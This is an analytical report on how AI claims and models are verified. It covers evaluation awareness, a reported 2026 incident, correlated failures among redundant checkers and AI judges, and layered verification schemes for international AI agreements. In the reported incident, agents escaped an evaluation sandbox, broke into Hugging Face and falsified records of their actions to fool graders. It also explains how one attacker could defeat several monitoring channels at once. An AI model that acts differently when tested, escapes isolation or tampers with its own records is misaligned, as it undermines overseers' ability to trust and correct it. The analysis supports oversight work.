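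Suppose that each of three tests catches 90% of dangerous models that don't recognise it, but that one dangerous model in five recognises all such tests and behaves well in them. If the tests are otherwise independent, the share of dangerous models that pass all three is:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 20.1%

No number of extra tests of this kind could bring the figure below 20%. Attested hardware doesn't help either, because it can prove that the model gave the answers but not that it would behave the same way outside a test.

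Evaluators already take this problem seriously. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

Measurements from July 2026 show how models can act on beliefs about a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of the agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answer. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of at least some of their actions, though all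 the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments. The sample consisted of agents that had used an unauthorised message board, so it was far from typical, and the results do not give a general rate of evaluation awareness. But they do mean that even full transcripts, which should let an outsider check a score, can be unreliable when the model can tamper with them.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and attempts at concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat to pursue long-term goals beyond the task at hand.

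Evidence from outside formal tests is the best complement to behavioural tests. METR points to two kinds. One is the model's private reasoning, provided the company has not trained the model to make that reasoning look good. The other is monitoring of how the model behaves in everyday use inside the company. An evaluator usually has to get both from the company, so using them to guard against deception by the model means relying more on the company's honesty.

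### Three accounts of one incident

The July incident shows how to trace an evaluator's evidence to its source. During the cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood each published the report by Wijk and colleagues. METR and Redwood count as one source here because two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR wrote their report.

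OpenAI investigated its own systems and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It also used the METR and Redwood researchers' work in its analysis, so some of the agreement between the two August reports comes from that shared work.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and interviewed nine of its researchers. OpenAI supplied their transcripts and their copy of the agents' messages, and decided which dates were in scope. Wijk's team had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure or to the main model involved. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they mostly analysed it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

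They did test the data they were given by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. This was a good check for missing transcripts, but it compared one set of OpenAI's records with another.

The most independent evidence came from Hugging Face. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did. It later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). To do this, it matched logs from a code sandbox the agents had used with records from its own platform. It also decoded most of the hidden material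 with open models, mainly GLM-5.2, rather than OpenAI's.

The accounts agree on when the attack ended. Hugging Face reported that it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. OpenAI could not have produced this agreement just by giving the same records to several people. But Hugging Face could observe only what reached its systems or remained in the sandbox, so claims about what the agents were thinking and how many took part rest mainly on OpenAI's records.

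### Payment, access and freedom to publish

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

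OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the two sides tried to agree on wording that described each removal. It had stronger rights over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says the staff were checking for confidential information and that it changed no conclusions because of their review. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers of such a report can learn what METR found and was allowed to publish, but they can't infer much from what it leaves out.

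Time is another constraint. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, one fewer than it had agreed with OpenAI. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power and called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

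Changing who pays would solve part of the problem. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of capital spending would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per large company at the time. They compare the present arrangement to that of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while supposed to be auditing the company.

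A common fund would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to be rotated and to follow professional rules, because they might still own shares in a company or hope to work there. Assessors with independent funding would still need the company to provide the model, the logs and enough time, so they also propose guaranteed access and a protected way to report interference.

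### Assurance levels and embedded evaluators

AVERI launched in January 2026 alongside *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that set out the four levels of audit. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough to support treaties between states.

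The levels describe the strength of an audit rather than the safety of a model, so a dangerous model could receive a very thorough audit. They are useful because "independently tested" could otherwise mean anything from a few days of questions to permanent inspection. Even Level 1 assumes a few weeks of testing, more than SecureBio got for Astra.

AVERI has its own ties to the AI industry. Its founder, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI for seven years, and its donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company. Brundage expects insurers to push companies towards audits. AVERI and Google staff also wrote the paper on the Gemini pilot together. None of this shows bias, but AVERI's agreement with Google about how well the pilot worked is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from an outsider would be.

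In autumn 2026, after a series of incidents with their models, AI companies promised evaluators much closer access. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR describes this as the first such partnership in the field. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed interest in a similar arrangement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

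The only concrete result NPR described in its report on these pledges was the Accenture partnership. Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, so a damaging evaluation could hurt its own sales. Neither company's press release addressed this. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

Embedding evaluators could still fix weaknesses in current evaluations. An evaluator permanently on site does not have to finish in four days, and might watch a model in everyday use or examine records before anyone has selected them. Wijk and colleagues got a much fuller set of transcripts only because OpenAI invited them back. But an embedded evaluator gets its information through the company's own systems. If Anthropic brought in a second firm to read the same logs, that firm might catch Accenture's mistakes,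 but the arrangement would not meet Level 4, which requires several teams with no shared dependencies.

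## Why separate channels fail together

Two firms that read the same company's logs obviously both depend on those logs. Other shared dependencies are easier to miss because the channels come from different makers and look unrelated. These dependencies fall into five classes.

The most familiar reason separate channels fail together is that they share a key or component. The attestation reports from a server's main processor and its GPU carry different companies' signatures, but both reports depend on the host, so an attack like TEE.fail can defeat both.

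Channels can also share a reference or dataset. A quantised model will pass both an output test and a rerun if the developer supplied the quantised version as the reference for each.

Channels that are separate on paper may not be independent if they share staff or funding. One experiment on reliable software used specifications in three different languages, but the same person wrote all three. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) that the specifications were independent only in their syntax.

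Channels may share a design assumption. Behavioural tests, for example, all assume that a model acts the same way in a test as elsewhere, and evaluation awareness can make that false for all of them at once. Knight and Leveson mention a similar hardware failure, in which an aircraft crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Finally, one attacker may be able to reach both channels. A chip's signing key and a power meter share no parts, but a company that owns the building may be able to extract the key and tamper with the meter. This matters only when someone is trying to cheat. The other four kinds of dependency can also make channels fail together by accident, and software engineers have measured how often that happens.

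### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. This works best if different versions fail on different inputs, and Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test whether they do.

Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a well-tested reference program.

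Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. If failures were independent, about 127 inputs would be expected to cause multiple failures, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Irvine program failed 97 times, and one particular Virginia program failed on 94 of the same inputs. The students had often made the same mistakes, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot to check for 180°.

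Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They argued that the program was small, the testing was inadequate and the student programmers had worked too casually, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

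In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the other team had never tested for independence. Counting identical faults was not enough, because even seemingly unrelated mistakes could make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs that one of the critics had worked on, which found that failures were not independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to the way programmers worked would probably do little to prevent such failures.

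The critics' objection about scale is reasonable, since the longest program had only about 1,000 lines. But the NASA result makes it hard to attribute the shared failures to carelessness in one class. Extra versions still helped, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. Voting in groups of three cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the published rates, voting would have cut it to about one.

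### Programs written by AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same specification and AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of the 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

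Writing the programs in different languages hardly helped. The Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. Nearly all the inputs that caused joint failures must therefore have caused them in every language.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which would make the specification a shared dependency. Knight and Leveson had ruled out ambiguity as a cause of the common faults in their own experiment, so the two studies differ on how much the specification contributed. Voting still cut the agents' average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed.

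*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test, in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all the versions, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

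### AI models as judges

Evaluators also use language models to mark answers and to read logs that are too long for people. Two studies in 2025 found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a second model from another company may not be an independent checker.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

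When a model marks answers without an answer key, it can accept a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges in the study favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

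Newer models have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option.

The vote did beat the average model, which scored about 0.75, so a user who did not know which model was best might still prefer the vote. But if the models had made independent errors at their measured rates, the majority would have been correct about 98% of the time, even with the weak models included.

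At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, 15 people guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the result to mean that the group collectively "knows" the answers. Even when one model is right, someone would still have to know which one to believe.

The test itself also had shared dependencies. The researchers reached all 15 models through one gateway, OpenRouter, so a fault there could have affected every result. One question had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one model gave the answer marked as correct.

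### How little a larger group can add

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much a group gains from extra members when their errors are similar. They asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and collected about 2.5 million answers. If the correlation between the members' errors is ρ, a group of N has the same average squared error as this number of independent answers:

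effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The correlation between answers from the same model was typically about 0.91, so 30 answers were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.59, which would make 30 answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. In practice, groups of 30 copies of one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been as likely to be too high as too low, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

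Letting the copies discuss their answers reduced the spread of those answers by 93%, but it did not reduce the error they had in common. When several AI checkers agree after a discussion, an evaluator should therefore not count their agreement as further evidence.

These models had at most 72 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though these were also older models. Part of that correlation comes from the events being forecast. If two forecasters each sensibly give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both are off by 80 percentage points.

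### What carries over to verification

These results apply most directly where verification relies on software or AI judges. Two separately written proof checkers may mishandle the same unusual proof. If a regulator has two companies' models read the same transcripts, both may miss the same suspicious passage. Using models from different companies does not make their mistakes independent, but it is still worthwhile because one dishonest company would control only one of the readers.

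The numbers do not transfer to other channels. A correlation between models answering law questions cannot be used to estimate how often a power meter and a chip's signature fail together. The experiments also measured honest mistakes on questions that nobody had chosen to fool a particular set of checkers. A prover who looks for cases that defeat every checker could make them fail together considerably more often than they did in these experiments.

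### The common-cause model

Reliability engineers use a *common-cause model* to estimate the effect of a shared dependency. Suppose each of two channels accepts a share p of false claims, and a fraction c of those mistakes come from a cause that defeats both channels. That cause makes both accept a share cp of false claims. Each channel also makes independent mistakes on a share (1 − c)p, and these coincide with probability ((1 − c)p)². Together:

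P(both accept a false claim) ≈ cp + ((1 − c)p)²

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability p = 0.1, and a common cause accounts for a share c = 0.1 of each channel's failures. The probability that both fail is then 0.01 + 0.0081, or about 0.018, compared with 0.01 if the channels were independent. A correlation of ρ = 0.09 describes the same pair, but c shows more directly how much the verifier could gain by removing the common cause.

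With more than two channels, the number of channels replaces the exponent 2. The first term stays the same because the common cause makes all of them fail.

| Channels that must all pass | No common cause | c = 0.02 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.16% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.29% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.21% | 1.01% |

When c is 0.1, no number of extra channels can bring false acceptances below 1%.

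To estimate c, an engineer runs the channels on the same cases and counts how often they fail together. When failures are rare, c is roughly the joint failure rate in excess of chance, divided by the failure rate of one channel. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, and the average pair failed together on about 13. Chance would account for about 0.4 of those, so c was only about 1.8%. Even so, the average pair failed together about 36 times as often as independent programs would have.

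Pairs of programs varied widely around the average. The Irvine program that failed 97 times shared 97% of those failures with one Virginia program, but the shared failures made up only 4% of the Virginia program's 2,297. Many other pairs never failed together. A single value of c can therefore be badly wrong for a particular pair of channels.

Knight and Leveson could make this calculation because they ran all the programs on the same inputs and knew the right answers. Researchers in AI verification usually test channels separately, with different hardware and different fakes. Real use would not supply the missing data, because no one records a failure when a false claim gets past every channel.

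Showing that c is small also takes many trials. If the first channel accepts 150 false claims and the second rejects all of them, the verifier can be 95% confident that c is below about 2%. But if each channel accepts only a tenth of false claims, finding 150 that pass the first would take about 1,500 trials. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

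### The cheapest way past every channel

In the common-cause model, failures are accidents. A prover who intends to cheat can choose how to make the channels fail, so the verifier also needs to estimate how hard it would be to defeat all of them.

Suppose channel A fails if the prover steals a key, which takes 5 units of resources, or gains access to the site, which takes 8. Channel B fails if the prover gains access to the site or installs a false meter, which takes 10. Site access defeats both channels, so the prover needs only 8 units to defeat both. Adding the minimum for each channel, 5 for A and 8 for B, would overstate the total as 13.

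In general, the difficulty of cheating is the total difficulty of the easiest set of compromises that defeats every channel. It can be measured in money, time or the risk of getting caught. If better guards raised the difficulty of site access from 8 to 20, the prover would switch to stealing the key and installing a false meter, for a total of 15. Raising the difficulty of site access beyond 15 would therefore gain the verifier nothing unless one of the other attacks also became harder.

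The calculation also helps a verifier choose a third channel. A sophisticated device that could be defeated only through site access or by an attack costing 30 would leave the total cost of cheating at 8. An inspector who could be bribed for 4, but whose report does not depend on the site's equipment, would raise it to 12. The inspector would therefore add more to the cost of cheating than the device, despite being the weakest of the three channels on its own.

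Estimates of how hard each channel is to defeat are rough, and they depend on who the prover is. A company that owns the data centre already has site access, so it may be able to defeat channels A and B with almost no effort, even if an outsider would find this hard. Defeating one channel may also make another easier to defeat. For example, someone already inside the building may find it much easier to install a false meter.

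### A dependency audit

A verifier can audit a set of channels for these weaknesses before relying on them. The audit starts with a table of what each channel depends on, including its keys, equipment, reference data, staff, funding and assumptions. The example below is for the claim that a data centre serves only model M.

| Dependency | Attestation | Rerun of sampled replies | Supply-current check |
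|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's signing keys | A stolen key can forge reports | Not needed | Not needed |
| Protection from the site's owner | The owner may extract a key | Not needed if the rerun happens elsewhere | The owner may tamper with the sensor |
| Reference data from the company | Approved program | Committed weights | Baseline recording |
| Complete list of chips | Unlisted chips send no reports | Their work is not in the sample | They have no sensor |

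The auditor should trace each entry to its origin. Two databases, for instance, may turn out to be copies of the same company file.

Next, the auditor looks for a single failure that would defeat every channel. In this example, it is an incomplete list of chips. A company could run another model on unlisted chips, and all three channels would still pass. The reference data is less of a single point of failure because the company would have to falsify three different things. If no single failure is enough, the auditor looks for the easiest combination of failures that would defeat every channel.

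A *red team*, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, should then try to get one false claim past all the channels. Testing each channel separately would miss some of the best attacks. In the earlier example, one team would report that a stolen key defeats A for 5, and another that site access defeats B for 8. Neither report would show that 8 is enough to defeat both. A single team with one budget has a reason to look for the shared weakness.

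Finally, the verifier mixes claims it knows to be false with the ordinary ones and counts how many pass each channel and how many pass all of them. To create these false claims, somebody has to run a substitute model or undeclared training, so the verifier needs a cooperative company or its own equipment. The channels' operators should not know which claims are false. The verifier should also keep the results secret, because a list of the false claims that passed would be very useful to a cheat.

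Suppose the verifier inserts 200 false claims and each of two channels accepts 20 of them. If the failures were independent, both would accept about two of the same claims. If both accept six, c is about 0.24. Because six is a small number, the true value of c could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.6. A test of this size can reveal a serious common cause but is too small to measure a minor one. It also covers only the types of false claim that the verifier thought of.

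### The case against adding channels

Extra channels can introduce new problems. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a hardware system less reliable, because it adds components that can break. In verification, every new device costs money, needs protection and may raise false alarms.

If a claim must pass every channel, adding a channel can cause the verifier to accept a claim that the others would have rejected, but only indirectly, by weakening them. A sensor with a network connection might give an attacker a way into the other equipment. People may also become less careful. Advocates of N-version programming argued that developers might get reliable software by combining versions that had not been fully tested. Inspectors could make the same mistake by checking seals less thoroughly because they know there is also a camera.

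False alarms put a clearer limit on the number of channels. Suppose each channel accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones, that c is 0.1, and that false alarms are independent. Adding a fourth channel to three would stop about 7 more of every 10,000 false claims, but it would also reject about 430 more of every 10,000 true ones. Unless false alarms were very easy to resolve, the fourth channel would not be worth adding.

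The value of the second or third channel depends on what else the verifier could do with the money. Knight and Leveson complained in 1990 that only one university experiment had compared N-version programming with alternatives such as better testing. In the common-cause model, keeping three channels and reducing c from 0.1 to 0.02 would lower false acceptances from 1.07% to 0.29%, while adding a fourth channel instead would lower them only to 1.01%. Reducing c would also add no false alarms, provided the change did not make the individual channels less accurate.

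## Assembling a complete check from several layers

Extra channels do little good if they all check the same part of a claim. Reruns, fingerprints and proofs might all show that a company's replies came from the model it declared, while the company trained a forbidden model in a building nobody knew about. Baker and colleagues therefore first list what a verifier has to establish, then look for channels that could establish each item. Their list is for an agreement between states about large-scale AI work, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

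### Four subgoals and six layers

To be confident that a state is complying, the verifier has to meet four subgoals:

1. Check that the state reported its declared work accurately.
2. Check that the declared work follows the rules.
3. Check that known data centres did no large-scale work that the state left out of its declaration.
4. Check that the state has no hidden data centres, including scattered groups of chips that add up to a large one.

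The list builds on the IAEA's practice of checking whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. Narrower claims need fewer checks. To enforce a cap on how many chips a state may own, the verifier only has to look for hidden chips, since it doesn't matter what the chips do. To confirm which model a company serves, the verifier only has to check that the company reported that work accurately.

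A *verification layer* is a set of similar mechanisms that could, if complete, meet all four subgoals on its own. Baker and colleagues propose six such layers.

| Layer | Checks on declared work | Check for undeclared work at known sites | Check for hidden data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Chips sign records of their work and test results | The records cover everything each chip did | Chips refuse to run forbidden work |
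| Network taps | Trusted computers compare traffic with the declaration and run tests | Traffic shows no other work | Inspectors track chips, or locked servers refuse forbidden work |
| Analogue sensors | Trusted computers rerun samples and run tests | Declared work accounts for the power used | As for network taps |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report false declarations or broken rules | Staff report secret projects | Builders and suppliers report secret sites |
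| Interviews | Staff contradict the declaration | Staff contradict each other about what the chips did | Staff let slip that a site exists |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages or hacked files expose a false report | The same sources expose a secret project | The same sources expose a secret site |

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and outlined a defence against every form of evasion they identified, but did not build or attack any of the layers.

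### Why the weakest subgoal matters most

A violation goes undetected only if every layer that could catch it misses it, so each added layer makes detection more likely. But someone who cheats can choose the kind of violation, and will prefer the one the verifier is least likely to notice. The detection probabilities in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that the layers fail independently.

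| Subgoal | Sensors, reruns and chip tracking | Whistleblowers | Intelligence | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work is accurate | 90% | 40% | 20% | 95% |
| Declared work follows the rules | 80% | 50% | 10% | 91% |
| No undeclared work at known sites | 70% | 40% | 20% | 86% |
| No hidden data centres | 20% | 30% | 50% | 72% |

With sensors, reruns and chip tracking alone, a state that built a hidden data centre would have a 20% chance of getting caught. The two other layers raise this to 72%, which is the strength of the whole system. A hidden data centre doesn't have to get past the checks on declared work, because nobody declares it. Multiplying the four chances of escape in the last column would therefore wrongly suggest that only about one violation in 5,700 goes unnoticed. For the same reason, raising the accuracy check from 95% to 99.9% would not help the verifier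 catch a state that hides its chips.

Baker and colleagues note two exceptions to this rule. A hidden data centre may cost so much that a state prefers a violation with a higher risk of detection. A state could also split a violation, doing half the work at known sites and half at hidden ones, so that each half is too small to notice. To guard against splitting, the verifier could aim to detect, at each kind of site, violations half as large as the agreement's limit.

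### What employees could report

The three personnel-based layers need little or no new technology, so states could set them up sooner than the others. They rely on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret.

Whistleblowers in different jobs can reveal different things. An engineer may notice that the declared training data is not what the team used. A data-centre manager may know that some chips are running an unreported project. A hidden site involves builders, electricians, chip suppliers, and finance and legal staff, many of whom work outside AI research. A state that wanted to defeat the technical layers as well might also need hardware security experts. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 such experts, counting graduate students, so a verifier could offer most of them a chance to speak.

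OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. Meta's Llama 3 had 529 and Google's Gemini had 1,254. These figures are only a rough guide to how many people would have to help conceal a model. Many contributors to a secret model might not know that it broke any rules, and such lists leave out builders and suppliers.

Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 30 know, the chance falls to 26%. If the state also picks those 30 for their loyalty, and this cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, it falls to 3%. Real employees don't decide independently, because the same threat can silence all of them.

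Encrypted messages may not protect a whistleblower whose office has cameras and whose computer belongs to the employer. Baker and colleagues would require employers to send relevant staff regularly to an office that the verifier has secured. All visits would last equally long, so their length wouldn't reveal who had talked. Employees could read the parts of the declaration about their own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representative could see. Even an employee who knew of no violation might recognise a false statement there.

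The employer might leave out the people who know most, or send impostors. The verifier could compare names with published papers and ask questions that only someone in the job could answer. Sending impostors would also add people who could report the deception. A company as large as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, could realistically send only a small share of its staff.

Rewards encourage reports but also give people a reason to invent them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information leads to. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that other evidence confirms.

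Automation is a longer-term problem because fewer people will know what a company is training if AI systems do more of the research and engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that managers and people who build and maintain data centres might remain. They also raise the possibility of requiring AI systems that do engineering work to report violations and refuse to help with them, though a cheat could try to remove that behaviour.

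### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody wants to report it. If two engineers give different accounts of which chips trained a model, the verifier knows what to investigate. But accomplices can rehearse their answers, and this is easier for a small group than a large one. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

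Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the other state's permission. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than its own work. But a government may refuse to reveal how it obtained the evidence, which makes the evidence hard for others to judge. Counterintelligence can also reduce what the agencies find, especially if the state watches a small, carefully chosen team.

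In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that spying and cyberattacks could give a state reliable, continuing access to every computation in a rival's data centres. They think intelligence is more useful for finding out whether a declaration is incomplete. This fits the fourth subgoal well, which only requires an agency to discover that a hidden site exists, not to work out everything its chips are doing.

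### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can photograph construction, and infrared images can show the heat a data centre gives off. But a state can build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. Electricity records may reveal a large load, but not whether AI chips are using it.

Purchase records provide another lead, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes research that uses customs data to find countries through which restricted chips may be passing. Suppliers can forge documents, but this takes more accomplices. Baker and colleagues treat all these sources as supplements rather than layers, because a determined state could get around them. They still make concealment more complicated. For example, few companies have built underwater data centres, so a state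 hiding a data centre this way might have to hire one of them, and its staff could reveal the project.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, so there may be no single large building to find. But the chips come from very few factories. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants made the more advanced kinds in 2023.

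Suppose factories have recorded a million chips and a state has secretly moved 5,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 1,000 chips picked at random from the list, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The sample can't reveal unlisted chips, so the verifier also has to watch the factories and trace chips sold before the tracking began.

### How independent the six layers are

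Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". This is more accurate for some of them than for others.

The on-chip layer depends on the others to deal with hidden data centres. Chips locked against forbidden work would make a hidden data centre useless, but the verifier would first have to find any factories that could make unlocked chips, as well as any older chips without the lock. Baker and colleagues expect this would probably take informants, intelligence and satellite images. They say much the same about servers with a lock built into the case.

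Network taps and analogue sensors measure different things but may send their data to the same place. Both layers need computers that the two sides trust to analyse the readings and test the declared models. One solution is a *trusted cluster*, a small data centre where the verifier supplies and runs the machines and the prover controls what information leaves. If the prover found a way to alter the cluster's results, both layers could fail at every known data centre. The verifier could reduce this risk by repeating the analysis on machines from different suppliers, or by using trusted computers at each site, although the on-site computers would be harder to vet.

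Harack and colleagues' proposals have a similar dependency. They describe two ways for a data centre to commit to a record of its work, one using attestation features in existing chips and the other using new network hardware. They suggest running both as independent mechanisms. The two create their records independently, but both send the underlying data to a neutral data centre for checking and rely on inspectors to make sure that nobody has changed the hardware.

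Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same employees, so a small, loyal team could defeat both. Such a team could also make it harder for a foreign agency to recruit a source. In the invented table, the chance of finding a hidden data centre would fall from 72% to 20% if the team defeated both whistleblowing and intelligence. Intercepted messages and hacked files are somewhat more independent because they don't require anyone on the team to talk.

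The technical and personnel-based layers are the most independent of each other. Stealing a chip's key doesn't stop an engineer from reporting a violation, and may require help from more people who could report the theft. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that even changing an existing chip design would normally need several sign-offs and leave a paper trail.

Against a determined state, the six layers therefore probably provide closer to three independent checks: the chips, the external devices with their trusted computers, and the people. Intelligence might add a fourth if it doesn't depend mainly on human sources.

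### Physical access and unfinished technology

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the personnel-based layers. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective" for many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues count them as full layers but say their reliability is unclear. Harack and colleagues think personnel-based evidence is "less suitable" as independent support for an agreement, but useful because states could set it up quickly.

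The caution seems right for a claim such as how many operations a training run took, which few employees could confirm precisely. Hidden data centres are different because sensors can't monitor a site the verifier hasn't found, but builders and suppliers may know about it. Their reports can also lead inspectors to physical evidence, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on their word alone.

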